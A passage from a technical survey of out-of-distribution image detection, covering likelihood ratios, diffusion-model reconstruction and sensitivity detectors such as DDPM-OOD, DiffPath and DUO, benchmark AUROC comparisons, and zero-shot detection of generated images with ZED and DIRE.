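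Other published figures for that pair are much higher, such as the 0.995 for DoSE in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024). Image preparation may explain part of the difference, because the faces have to be shrunk to the size of the photographs. Heng and colleagues found that their own detector scored 0.999 on the pair when only the photographs were enlarged, which blurred them, but 0.502 when both sets were resized the same way.

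### Comparing two likelihoods

Other fixes divide the likelihood by a second one that captures what all images have in common. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) came to this idea in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* while studying bacterial DNA. The likelihood of a DNA sequence under their model depended heavily on its share of the bases G and C, a general property that does little to identify the bacteria. In pictures of clothing and digits, the likelihood also depended heavily on the share of black background pixels, with a correlation of 0.85.

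They treat an image as a background part and a meaningful part, and assume that the two are independent. A second model p_0 learns only the background, and the detector score is

LLR(x) = log p(x) - log p_0(x)

If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels. To train p_0, Ren and colleagues replaced randomly chosen pixels in the training images, typically 10 to 20 percent of them, which destroys objects but keeps general statistics. With autoregressive models, the AUROC rose from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.089 to 0.994 for clothing against digits. For DNA it rose from 0.626 to 0.755. They tuned the method with other foreign data, such as grey versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, so the tester needs some idea of what foreign inputs look like.

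The method also depends on the kind of model. Heng and colleagues cite an AUROC of only 0.064 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN when a flow supplies the likelihoods. *Resultant* (2024) explains how this can happen. On average, the ratio widens the gap between familiar and foreign images by

E_foreign[log p_0(x)] - E_familiar[log p_0(x)]

which is positive only if the background model itself gives foreign images the higher likelihood. Nothing in the training guarantees that.

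A file compressor can replace the second model. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, argue that the likelihood mostly reflects how complex an image is, and that plain images score highly whatever they show. They correct for this with

S(x) = -log2 p(x) - L(x)

where L(x) is the number of bits that a lossless compressor needs for the image. A high S indicates a foreign image. A compressor that spends L(x) bits on an image implicitly gives it the probability 2^(-L(x)), so S is also a log likelihood ratio, with the compressor as the second model. It needs no extra training.

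Another variant uses a second model that takes into account only the immediate surroundings of each pixel. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) interprets the resulting ratio as the likelihood of the non-local structure alone, and argues that the split into background and meaning does not suit every image. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, this method reaches 0.969 and the compressor-corrected flow reaches 0.950.

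*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) argues that these ratios are the principled test rather than patches. If the tester knew the foreign distribution q, the best possible test would compare p(x) with q(x). Bishop's threshold is the special case in which q is uniform over all inputs, so dividing by it does not change the test. Such a q makes photographs, digits and noise equally likely, which is a poor description of the images a system will meet. A better q gives a better test, but choosing one means guessing which foreign images will arrive.

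### Model errors, geometry and the choice of units

The typicality explanation assumes that house numbers lie where the true density of photographs is high. Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath disputed this in 2021. They consider it more plausible that a perfect model of the photographs would give house numbers a very low density, and that the high values are errors of the trained model. Such errors can involve very little probability, because density is probability divided by volume. Suppose that house numbers occupy a region 2^4,000 times smaller than the region of photographs. A model that wrongly places 2^(-700) of its probability there gives house numbers a density 2^3,300 times that of photographs. Training hardly penalises this error because it takes almost no probability away from the photographs, and the model would almost never generate a house number.

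Hamidreza Kamkari and colleagues gave a geometric reason in 2024 why some regions are so small. Simple images vary in few directions, so they fill a thin, nearly low-dimensional sheet in the space of pixel values, where even a little probability produces a very high density. Kamkari's group proposed estimating an image's local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which the model's distribution spreads around it. Their test classifies an image as foreign if it has a high likelihood and a low local dimension.

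Even this cannot protect against every kind of foreign image. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which foreign distributions matter. For any fixed detector score, we can construct a foreign distribution by keeping the same fraction of familiar images at each value of the score, chosen by a feature that doesn't affect the score. The remaining images have a different distribution but the same distribution of scores, so the AUROC is 0.5.

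Such blind spots also occur with ordinary images. In Graham and colleagues' tests, a flow trained on upright celebrity faces detected upside-down faces with an AUROC of 0.579 using the likelihood, 0.512 using typicality and 0.696 using DoSE. Turning a face upside down leaves its colours and edges almost unchanged, and the likelihood seems to depend mostly on these.

Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh showed in 2021 that the ranking of images by density is partly arbitrary even with a perfect model, because density depends on how the images are encoded. Suppose the brightness b of a pixel lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2b, so that bright values are the densest. A file that stores b^2 instead contains the same information, but all its values are equally dense. If the file stores b^4, dark values are the densest. An invertible re-encoding can therefore make almost any image look like an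 outlier or stop it from looking like one.

A ratio of two densities does not have this problem, because re-encoding multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. This is a strong argument for likelihood ratios over plain likelihood and typicality, but it does not help the tester choose the second density.

### Likelihood under a diffusion model

Diffusion models can also assign higher likelihood to images from outside their training data. Heng and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 and used its likelihood bound as the detector score. The AUROC was 0.091 against SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and a model trained on CelebA scored 0.105 against the same dataset. A model trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10 reached 0.990. The average AUROC across twelve pairs of datasets was 0.689, and the test needed 1,000 network evaluations per image.

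They also tried Serrà and colleagues' compression correction. It raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN to 0.921, but with house numbers as the familiar images it lowered the AUROC from 0.990 to 0.080. A model trained on house numbers gives photographs a low likelihood, which is how the test detects them. But photographs are also hard to compress, and the correction subtracts their compressed size, which was evidently large enough to reverse the ranking. The correction reduced the average over the twelve pairs to 0.451.

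Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, built a ratio from a single diffusion model. The errors at low noise depend most on how plain an image is, so they let these errors play the part of the background model. Their complexity-corrected likelihood ratio is

CCLR(x) = L_(<k)(x) - L_(<T)(x)

where L_(<k) is the average denoising error over the noise levels below k, and L_(<T) is the average over all T levels. A low value marks a foreign image, one whose errors at low noise are small compared with its errors overall. They use absolute instead of squared errors and give high noise levels up to three times the weight of low ones, so the two averages are not strict likelihood bounds.

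They tested the ratio on 1,000 images from each dataset, with 100 noise levels per image. For clothing against digits, the AUROC was 1.000 whenever k was at most a third of T. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it was between 0.947 and 0.964 for the five values of k they tried, so the exact choice of k mattered little.

Goodier and Campbell also report an AUROC of 0.941 on the second pair for L_(<T) alone, which seems to contradict Heng and colleagues' 0.091. But Goodier and Campbell's plots show that CIFAR-10 photographs have a higher average error than house numbers at every noise level, so 0.941 makes sense only if a low error is taken as the sign of a foreign image. In the usual direction the AUROC would be about 0.059, close to what Heng and colleagues found for diffusion and Graham and colleagues for flows. If this reading is right, the papers agree that the plain score is reversed on this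 pair, and the ratio's advantage is that its direction is justified in advance.

### A likelihood test for generated images

In all of these tests, the foreign images come from another dataset. In *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024) use likelihood to detect generated images. Their detector, ZED, contains a model of real photographs and treats generated images as the foreign ones. The idea comes from detectors of machine-written text, which check how well a text fits a language model's word probabilities. Most image generators provide no comparable probabilities, so Cozzolino and colleagues turned to lossless image compression, which also predicts each value from its context.

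ZED averages each block of two by two pixels to halve the size of the image, and repeats this twice more. At each of the three finer resolutions, a neural network predicts the pixels from the next smaller version. For every pixel it outputs a probability for each of the 256 possible values. The networks train only on real photographs. At resolution l, ZED then computes two averages over the pixels:

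NLL_l = average of -log P(actual value)

H_l = average of -(sum over k of P(k) log P(k))

NLL_l is the number of bits per pixel that a compressor using these probabilities would need. H_l is the entropy, the number of bits per pixel expected if the pixel values followed the predicted probabilities. The detector uses the gap D_l = NLL_l - H_l.

Subtracting the entropy removes the effect of complexity. A photograph of a crowd takes more bits to encode than one of a blue sky, but its expected number of bits is also higher. The gap between the actual and expected numbers resembles the typicality score, except that the expected value comes from the image's own context instead of an average over the training set.

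Suppose the network gives three possible values the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The entropy is 1.5 bits. Encoding the first value takes 1 bit and encoding either of the others takes 2, so the gap between the code length and the entropy is -0.5 or +0.5 bits. The gap averages zero if the probabilities are right. An image that contains the unlikely values too often has a positive average gap, and an image that always contains the most likely value has a negative one.

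Cozzolino and colleagues expected generated images to have positive gaps. Many did, but images from GLIDE, an early text-to-image diffusion model, had negative gaps on average, so the team also tried the absolute value of the gap. The gap was most informative at full resolution, and it grew more steeply from half to full resolution for generated images than for real ones. Their best detector score was |D_0 - D_1|, where D_0 and D_1 are the gaps at full and half resolution.

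ZED averaged an AUROC of 0.900 on 29,000 generated and 6,000 real images, arranged in 30 sets by generator and by source of the real photographs. The best of the ten existing detectors it was compared with, a classifier trained on images from latent diffusion models, averaged 0.894 but failed badly on some sets. AEROBLADE averaged 0.712 and DIRE 0.746. AEROBLADE's average is low partly because many of the sets come from generators without a latent diffusion autoencoder.

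| Generated images | Real photographs | ZED's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | RAISE | 1.000 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | RAISE | 0.992 |
| Midjourney | RAISE | 0.985 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | RAISE | 0.972 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | COCO | 0.714 |
| DALL·E 3 | RAISE | 0.781 |
| GLIDE | RAISE | 0.651 |

RAISE consists of uncompressed photographs and COCO of JPEG files. The two results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 also come from generated images of different sizes, 256 pixels wide in the COCO set and 512 in the RAISE set. The model normally produces images 512 pixels wide, so the smaller ones had probably lost some of the fine detail that ZED depends on. The lowest result, for GLIDE, is partly due to the choice of score. The absolute gap |D_0| would have reached 0.894 on that set, but it averaged only 0.864 overall.

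The average of 0.900 is probably somewhat optimistic for new generators, because Cozzolino and colleagues compared four scores and several sets of training photographs on the same images that they used for the final results. The best combination used about 106,000 COCO photographs, with JPEG-compressed copies added. ZED needs no generated images for training, but its results depend on which real photographs its networks learn from, and choosing different ones could lower the results considerably.

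Cozzolino and colleagues also looked for the threshold that gave the highest accuracy for each source of real photographs. ZED's best thresholds were close together, unlike those of the other detectors, so one setting could serve all sources. The researchers warn that the statistics may be unreliable for heavily compressed or resized images, which are common on the web.

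## Finding out-of-distribution images by adding noise and denoising

A tester can rebuild the image and measure how much it has changed, instead of computing a likelihood. Researchers were doing this with ordinary autoencoders by 2014, but the results depended heavily on the size of the code, the autoencoder's compressed representation of the image.

### The bottleneck of an ordinary autoencoder

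An autoencoder reconstructs even familiar images badly if its code is too small, but if the code is too large, it also reconstructs out-of-distribution images well and fails to detect them. Graham and colleagues trained autoencoders on several datasets. The one trained on SVHN house numbers distinguished them from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.994. The one trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.032 when the house numbers were out-of-distribution, because a network that can reconstruct photographs reconstructs simpler images even better.

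Shrinking the code by adding a fourth layer did not fix this. It raised the AUROC for clothing (FashionMNIST) against handwritten digits (MNIST) from 0.750 to 0.951, but lowered it for CIFAR-10 against CelebA faces from 0.753 to 0.664 and left it at 0.027 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. No setting worked on every pair, and a tester who has no out-of-distribution images cannot know which setting to choose.

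In 2022 Julian Wyatt and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with a diffusion model in their detector, AnoDDPM. It finds local anomalies within an image by adding noise up to one chosen level and denoising from there. The tester still has to choose that level for each dataset. Graham and colleagues adapted AnoDDPM to whole images and replaced its smooth simplex noise with Gaussian noise, which worked better for this purpose. Moving the starting point from step 250 to step 500 of 1,000 raised the AUROC from 0.378 to 0.510 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but lowered it from 0.918 to 0.815 for clothing against digits and from 0.904 to 0.748 for SVHN against CIFAR-10.

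### One hundred reconstructions

Graham and colleagues avoided the choice by using many noise levels at once. Their detector, which later papers call DDPM-OOD, works as follows:

1. Train a diffusion model on familiar images only, with 1,000 noise levels.
2. Make 100 noisy copies of the test image, at steps 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 1,000.
3. Run the reverse chain from each copy, which gives 100 reconstructions.
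4. Compare each reconstruction with the original by mean squared error and by LPIPS, which gives 200 distances.
5. Standardise each distance, using its mean and standard deviation over held-out familiar images.
6. Average the 200 standardised values. A high average marks a foreign image.

As a formula, with x_hat_t for the reconstruction from step t and d_m for the two distances, the detector score is

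score(x) = (1/200) sum over t and m of (d_m(x, x_hat_t) - mean_(m,t)) / sd_(m,t)

Standardising matters because the raw distances grow with the noise. A copy noised to step 1,000 is denoised into an unrelated picture, so its distance is large for every image and would dominate a plain average. After standardising, this distance is close to zero for most images and has little effect on the average. Graham and colleagues also tried fitting a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class classifier to the 200 distances, but the simple average did at least as well on all 15 pairs of datasets they tested.

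Reconstructing an image from all 100 starting points takes 10 + 20 + ... + 1,000 = 50,500 network evaluations with the ordinary reverse chain. Graham and colleagues used a faster sampler that covers the whole chain in 100 steps, which reduces the total to 1 + 2 + ... + 100 = 5,050. Using 25 starting points takes 1,225 evaluations and lowered the average AUROC by only 0.006. Using 13 takes 637 evaluations and lowered it by 0.015.

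Much of the computation goes into noise levels that provide little information. With a model trained on house numbers, reconstructions of in-distribution images still resembled the originals until about step 500 or 600, while reconstructions of out-of-distribution images began to drift after step 100 and looked almost nothing like the originals by step 400. Beyond about step 700, the outputs looked like new samples whatever the input. With limited computing power, it is therefore better to use the lower noise levels, although the useful range probably extends further for larger images.

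### Where DDPM-OOD works

DDPM-OOD beat density-of-states estimation (DoSE), the strongest of the flow-based likelihood tests, on 13 of the 15 pairs. The table gives AUROCs for some of these pairs, along with results using only one of the two distances.

| Familiar images | Foreign images | Squared error only | LPIPS only | Both | DoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.402 | 0.985 | 0.979 | 0.964 |
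| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.685 | 0.546 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.775 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.997 | 0.875 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| CelebA | CelebA, upside down | 0.865 | 0.876 | 0.933 | 0.696 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, mirrored | 0.505 | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |

Squared error alone still gives reversed scores on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, as expected from the gap decomposition, and LPIPS corrects this. However, LPIPS brings in outside knowledge, because Graham and colleagues computed it with AlexNet, a network trained to label photographs. The diffusion model is trained only on familiar images, but the detector also relies on what AlexNet learned from a much wider collection. LPIPS also scores no better than chance when the familiar images are CIFAR-10 photographs and the foreign ones are faces.

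Adding noise and denoising detects upside-down faces clearly better than likelihood does, because a diffusion model trained only on upright faces fills in missing detail as if the face were upright. Detection of mirrored images was close to chance for faces (AUROC 0.503) and CIFAR-10 photographs (0.505), and the AUROC exceeded 0.6 only for clothing (0.651) and house numbers (0.616). A mirrored face or car is as plausible as the original, so failing to flag it is arguably not a mistake.

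Graham and colleagues also tested medical images from MedNIST, which has six classes: X-rays of the hand and chest, CT scans of the abdomen, chest and head, and MRI scans of the breast. They trained a model on each class and treated the other five as out-of-distribution, at 64 by 64 and at 128 by 128 pixels. DDPM-OOD's lowest AUROC was 0.993, while DoSE fell to 0.765 for chest X-rays at the smaller size. The test resembles a real mistake, such as sending a chest X-ray to software for brain scans. It does not cover scans of the right organ that come from a different scanner or show an unusual disease, which are much closer to the training images. Graham and colleagues consider DDPM-OOD's delay acceptable in a hospital, where a result within minutes may be enough, but not in a self-driving car.

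### Hiding part of the image

*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) removes part of the image instead of adding noise to all of it. Its detector, LMD ("lift, map, detect"), divides the image into an 8 by 8 checkerboard and hides half of the squares, which the diffusion model then fills in. At each step of the reverse chain, LMD replaces the visible squares with those of the original, noised to the current level, so that the model fills the hidden squares to fit their surroundings. LMD inpaints the image ten times, swapping the hidden and visible squares each time. Its score is the median LPIPS distance between the original and the ten results.

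The average AUROC over 12 pairs was 0.907, and CIFAR-10 against SVHN reached 0.992. The choice of distance again made a large difference, as squared error scored 0.155 on that pair. Replacing the mask with noise up to step 500 gave 0.976, so hiding squares helped only a little there. With handwritten digits as the familiar images and Japanese characters as the foreign ones, hiding one large square in the middle lowered the AUROC to about chance, because it removed too much of each character for the model to restore.

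### The path from image to noise

Heng and colleagues do without reconstruction in their detector, DiffPath. They use DDIM inversion to carry the image to noise in ten steps and record the denoiser's estimates on the way. Each step moves the image by an amount proportional to the noise estimate, so the size of the estimate measures how fast the path moves. The difference between successive estimates measures how sharply it bends. Summed over the path, the two statistics are

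speed = sqrt(sum over t of ||e_theta(x_t, t)||^2)

bend = sqrt(sum over t of ||change in e_theta per step||^2)

In theory, these statistics differ between distributions, but the theory doesn't determine which distribution has the larger values. Heng and colleagues therefore fit a density to the statistics of familiar images and flag any image whose values are rare, whether high or low. The typicality test uses the same approach with different statistics.

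The bend alone cannot distinguish a photograph from its negative, because the two follow mirror-image paths with the same speed and bend. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 photographs and their negatives was exactly 0.500. Heng and colleagues replaced this single sum with six, the sums of the first, second and third powers of the noise estimates and of their changes. The odd powers keep the sign, and the AUROC rose to 0.994.

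DiffPath's main advantage is that it uses one diffusion model for every familiar dataset and refits only the small density. The average AUROC over 12 pairs was 0.931 with a model trained on celebrity faces; 0.850 with one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs; and 0.501 with an untrained network. The model therefore needs training, but not necessarily on the kind of images being tested.

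### Curvature, uncertainty and symmetry

Three other methods also use the denoiser without relying on the size of its error. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, divide the squared length of the score function by the curvature of the log density:

T(x) = ||grad log p_t(x)||^2 / (-trace of the second derivatives of log p_t at x)

The numerator and denominator of T have the same average over familiar data, so T should be close to 1 for a familiar image. For a Gaussian with d dimensions and variance s^2, T is ||x||^2/(d s^2), the squared distance from the centre divided by its typical value. The centre has T = 0, so it counts as foreign even though the density is highest there. Barkley and colleagues estimate the curvature with one random probe, which takes about as much computation as another pass through the network. They evaluate T at steps 1 and 300, fit a density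 to the values of T for familiar images, and use the more unusual of the two results.

*EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how uncertain the denoiser is about the clean image. The clean images compatible with a noisy one vary more in some directions than in others. *EigenScore* adds up the variances in the few directions where they vary most, at several noise levels, and flags images with a high total as out-of-distribution. It finds these directions by repeatedly making small changes to the noisy image and measuring how the denoiser's output changes.

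They argue that foreign images always have the larger denoising error on average, but they prove only that a denoiser trained on familiar images does worse on foreign images than one trained on those foreign images would. The proof does not account for how hard each kind of image is to denoise. Javid and colleagues, including Shoushtari, decompose the error gap and show that this difference in difficulty can make the error larger on familiar images. The argument therefore does not guarantee that EigenScore is higher for foreign images, although in measurements it often is.

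*GEPC* (2026) uses symmetry in the training images. If these images look much the same after a flip, a rotation or a small shift, then transforming a noisy image and denoising it should give nearly the same result as denoising it first and transforming the output. GEPC measures the difference between the two results over several noise levels and transformations. This difference should be larger for out-of-distribution images.

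### DUO: the error plus the sensitivity of internal features

Javid and colleagues propose DUO, a detector that combines the denoising error with how the denoiser's internal features respond to small changes in its input.

For the error part, DUO adds noise at steps 10, 25, 50, 100 and 150 of 1,000, runs the denoiser once at each level, and takes the mean squared error of the predicted clean image.

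For the sensitivity part, Javid and colleagues record the activations f of one layer inside the denoiser. They pick 32 random directions v_j of length 1, push the noisy image a small distance h = 0.1 forward and backward along each, and compute the response

r_j = (f(x_t + h v_j) - f(x_t - h v_j)) / (2h)

If the activations hardly change, every r_j is small. If they change strongly but always in the same few ways, the 32 responses line up along a few directions. Javid and colleagues stack the responses into a matrix R and sum the three largest eigenvalues of R R^T, which measure the strength of the three dominant patterns. Summing all the eigenvalues instead lowered the average AUROC on their main benchmark from 0.897 to 0.862.

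Javid and colleagues choose the layer, the noise levels and the balance between the two parts using 500 familiar images and no foreign ones. To choose the layer, they rotate the familiar images by 90, 180 or 270 degrees or flip them vertically, and use these copies as stand-ins for foreign images. They keep the layer whose sensitivity best separates the copies from the originals. For CIFAR-10, this layer is in the middle of the denoiser's second half, where the network is rebuilding the image from a coarse summary, and it separates the copies with an AUROC of 0.87. They then keep the three noise levels at which the sensitivity varies least, relative to its mean, across the familiar images.

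The two parts, standardised on familiar images, become z_R for the error and z_J for the sensitivity. The detector score is

S = g z_R + (1 - g) z_J

where g lies between 0 and 1. The turned copies also set g. Let D_R and D_J be how far the copies raise each part on average, in standard deviations, and let r be the correlation between the parts on familiar images. The weight that best separates the averages is

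g = (D_R - r D_J) / ((1 - r)(D_R + D_J))

as long as this lies between 0 and 1 and the copies are at least one standard deviation away from the originals. For CIFAR-10, D_R = 0.439, D_J = 2.629 and r = -0.096, so g is 0.21 and the sensitivity dominates. For celebrity faces g is 0.51.

Rotated copies are a reasonable stand-in for unfamiliar images when the familiar images have a natural upright position. A rotated microscope or satellite picture is as familiar as the original, so rotated copies of these would probably be little help in choosing the layer.

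### When reconstruction reverses: the two-sheet theorem

Javid and colleagues motivate the sensitivity part with an exactly solvable model. The familiar data lie on two parallel sheets at heights +1 and -1, with half of the data on each. The foreign data lie on a sheet halfway between, at height 0, and spread along it in the same way, so only the height distinguishes the two kinds.

Let w be the distance between the two familiar sheets, measured in standard deviations of the added noise, and let u be the height of a noisy point in the same units. The best denoiser for the familiar data predicts the clean height

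tanh(w u / 2)

and the variance that remains around this prediction is 1 - tanh^2(w u / 2). Near the midplane, where u is close to 0, the denoiser cannot tell which sheet a point came from. It predicts a height near 0, and the variance is close to 1. Far from the midplane the prediction is close to +1 or -1 and the variance is small.

The table below shows these formulas averaged over the noise. It omits errors along the sheets because they are equal for both kinds of data.

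| Distance between sheets, in noise units | Error, familiar | Error, foreign | Remaining variance, familiar | Remaining variance, foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.37 |

With heavy noise (first row), the denoiser predicts a height near 0 for every point. This is almost correct for foreign points and wrong for familiar ones, so familiar points have the larger error. With light noise (last row), the denoiser places familiar points on the correct sheet and foreign points on one of the two sheets, so foreign points have the larger error, as expected. The remaining variance is higher for foreign points in every row because they fall near the midplane more often.

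By the theorem, the errors are in the wrong order below some value of w and in the right order above some larger value, while the total remaining variance is higher for foreign data at every noise level short of the extremes. The same holds for the sum of only the few largest variances, provided they include the spread between the sheets. DUO avoids heavy noise because the difference in variance shrinks to zero as the noise grows, and is already only 0.03 in the first row.

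By Miyasawa's identity, the remaining variance appears in the derivative of the denoiser's output, so the theorem alone suggests measuring sensitivity at the output, much as EigenScore does. Javid and colleagues argue for an internal layer because a nearly perfect denoiser can lose the signal in its last steps. Familiar points rarely land near the midplane, so a network can respond incorrectly there with almost no increase in training loss. In trained networks tested with house numbers as the foreign images, internal layers reacted more strongly to these than to familiar images, while the output reacted about equally to both or less to the foreign ones. The theory does not identify which layer to use, so the layer is chosen using rotated copies.

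The theorem covers only one way the error can reverse. The error also reverses in the one-pixel example, but there the best denoiser's derivative is the same for every input, so its output sensitivity cannot separate the more tightly clustered foreign data from the training data. It is unknown whether house numbers lie "between" kinds of photographs in any useful sense, so the case for sensitivity on real images rests on experiments.

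### Twelve pairs of datasets

Javid and colleagues compared the detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA, treating each dataset in turn as in-distribution and the other three as out-of-distribution. The table gives each detector's AUROCs and, where they report them, the number of network evaluations and the time per image on one Nvidia A100 GPU.

| Detector | Average of 12 pairs | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Evaluations | Seconds |
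|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.584 | 0.545 | 0.480 | | |
| SCOPED | 0.756 | 0.658 | 0.446 | | |
| LMD | 0.771 | 0.821 | 0.569 | 10,000 | 190.85 |
| GEPC | 0.784 | 0.750 | 0.427 | 16 | 0.15 |
| DiffPath | 0.784 | 0.729 | 0.475 | 10 | 0.29 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.817 | 0.944 | 0.462 | 350 | 3.62 |
| EigenScore | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.642 | 7,000 | 9.48 |
| DUO | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.657 | 197 | 0.28 |

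DUO uses 197 evaluations, two for each of 32 directions at each of three noise levels and five for the error. It is as fast as DiffPath despite needing many more evaluations, because they can run in parallel, while each of DiffPath's ten steps has to wait for the previous one.

Both parts of DUO contribute. The error alone averaged 0.704 and was badly reversed, at 0.148, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and SVHN's house numbers as the foreign ones. The sensitivity alone averaged 0.856 and reached 0.988 on that pair. With the datasets swapped, the error was the better signal, at 0.993 against 0.861 for the sensitivity. The combination did well in both directions because the weight g differs between familiar datasets.

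DUO also has clear failures. On CIFAR-100 against CelebA, it scored 0.544, while DiffPath scored 0.887 and DUO's error part alone scored 0.697. Choosing the layer using rotated copies probably contributed to these failures. When Javid and colleagues chose the layer and noise levels using a separate out-of-distribution dataset, the average rose from 0.897 to 0.920.

The differences between methods grew on larger images. When the familiar images were photographs of faces at 256 by 256 pixels and the foreign ones were animal faces and microscope pictures, DUO averaged 0.999, GEPC 0.826 and EigenScore 0.716. With ImageNet photographs at 64 by 64 pixels against house numbers, DUO reached 0.952 and DDPM-OOD only 0.208, which means DDPM-OOD usually ranked the house numbers as more familiar than the photographs. LPIPS makes DDPM-OOD robust on CIFAR-10, but not on every collection of photographs.

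### Limits of the small-image benchmarks

The same detector can get very different results on the same pair of datasets in different papers. These are the published AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against SVHN:

| Detector | Original paper | Heng and colleagues' rerun | Javid and colleagues' comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | 0.979 | 0.390 | 0.944 |
| LMD | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.821 |
| DiffPath | 0.910 | | 0.729 |

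Heng and colleagues got 0.390 for DDPM-OOD with 350 evaluations instead of 5,050. The smaller number of evaluations does not explain this score, since Graham and colleagues still reached 0.966 with 343. The 0.390 is close to the 0.402 that Graham and colleagues got from squared error alone, although Heng and colleagues describe the method as using a perceptual distance. Whatever the cause, differences between implementations can change a score by more than 0.059, the average gap between DUO and EigenScore.

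Resizing images can also change the result substantially. DiffPath's average with the ImageNet model was 0.942 when Heng and colleagues enlarged only one of the two datasets in a pair, and 0.850 when they stopped doing so. Shrinking may leave traces as well. In Javid and colleagues' tests with CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset, DiffPath scored 0.554 against CIFAR-100, whose images are already 32 pixels wide, and 0.993 against TinyImageNet, whose images have to be shrunk from 64. Both foreign datasets contain everyday objects, so resizing plausibly explains the difference, though nobody has tested this here.

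Small differences in the tables mean little. Javid and colleagues used 500 familiar and 500 foreign images for each pair, so an AUROC near 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.017. DUO's lead over EigenScore on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, 0.657 to 0.642, is smaller than that. The reversals are far too large to be due to sampling error. The benchmarks show these reversals well and are also a reasonable guide to relative running times.

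These results are much weaker evidence of how a detector would perform in use. House numbers, faces and photographs of objects differ in colour, texture and camera, so a detector can separate them without recognising what they show. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are harder to separate because both contain photographs of similar style, with different subjects. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset, five of the eight detectors above scored below 0.5. An average AUROC of 0.897 also doesn't give the number of false alarms at a usable threshold, which a hospital or factory, where nearly every image is familiar, would need to know before switching a detector on.

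## Detecting generated images by inverting and rerunning the whole chain

A real photograph and a good synthetic picture of the same scene differ far less than photographs and images of house numbers do. In March 2023, Wang and colleagues tried to expose the difference by converting an image all the way to noise and back without adding any randomness. Their detector, DIRE (diffusion reconstruction error), takes 20 DDIM steps in each direction. The absolute differences between the image and its reconstruction form an error map the same size as the image. A classifier uses this map to estimate the probability that the image was generated, and a probability above 0.5 counts as a detection.

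Wang and colleagues inverted and rebuilt the images with ADM, a diffusion model that works directly on pixels, using a version trained on photographs of bedrooms. They then trained a classifier on the error maps of real and generated images. The classifier is ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers. It receives the whole map instead of a single number, so it can use the pattern of the errors as well as their size. It can also learn any incidental difference between the two sets of maps.

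### Where the error enters

The formulas are simpler after a change of scale. Let y_t = x_t / sqrt(a_t), and let s_t = sqrt((1 - a_t)/a_t). Then y_t is the clean image plus noise with standard deviation s_t, the noise scale. A step of the DDIM sampler becomes

y_t = y_(t+1) - (s_(t+1) - s_t) e_theta(x_(t+1), t+1)

To undo this step exactly, the inversion would have to add back the same amount. But that amount depends on the noise estimate at x_(t+1), which is the point the inversion is trying to find. DIRE uses the estimate at the current point instead:

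y_(t+1) = y_t + (s_(t+1) - s_t) e_theta(x_t, t)

Going one step out and one step back therefore changes the image by

returned y_t - original y_t = -(s_(t+1) - s_t) (e_theta(x_(t+1), t+1) - e_theta(x_t, t))

The error in one step is the length of the step times the change in the noise estimate along it. If the estimate never changed, the path from image to noise would be a straight line and the image would come back intact. The error depends on how sharply the path bends, which the DiffPath detector's bend statistic also measures. The errors accumulate over a whole chain because each step starts from a point that is already slightly wrong. With 20 steps across 1,000 noise levels, each step is long, spanning 50 levels.

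### One pixel, out and back

A single pixel shows the size of the effect. As the steps get shorter, the sampler approaches a differential equation in which the slope dy/ds equals the noise estimate. If the data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the best possible noise estimate is y s/(1 + s^2), so

dy/ds = y s/(1 + s^2)

The exact solution grows in proportion to sqrt(1 + s^2), where s is the noise scale. Going from scale 1 to scale 2 multiplies a value by 1.581, and going back divides it by the same number.

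Starting from a value x at noise scale 1, where the slope is 0.5x, one inversion step to noise scale 2 gives 1.5x. The slope there is 0.4 times 1.5x, or 0.6x, so the step back subtracts 0.6x and gives 0.9x instead of x. With two steps of half the length in each direction, the value goes through 1.25x to 1.538x and returns through 1.231x to 0.947x.

| Steps in each direction | Value at noise scale 2 | Value after returning |
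|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.500x | 0.900x |
| 2 | 1.538x | 0.947x |
| 4 | 1.559x | 0.973x |
| 20 | 1.577x | 0.994x |
| Exact path | 1.581x | 1.000x |

Doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error. The denoiser in this example is perfect, so all of the error comes from the step length.

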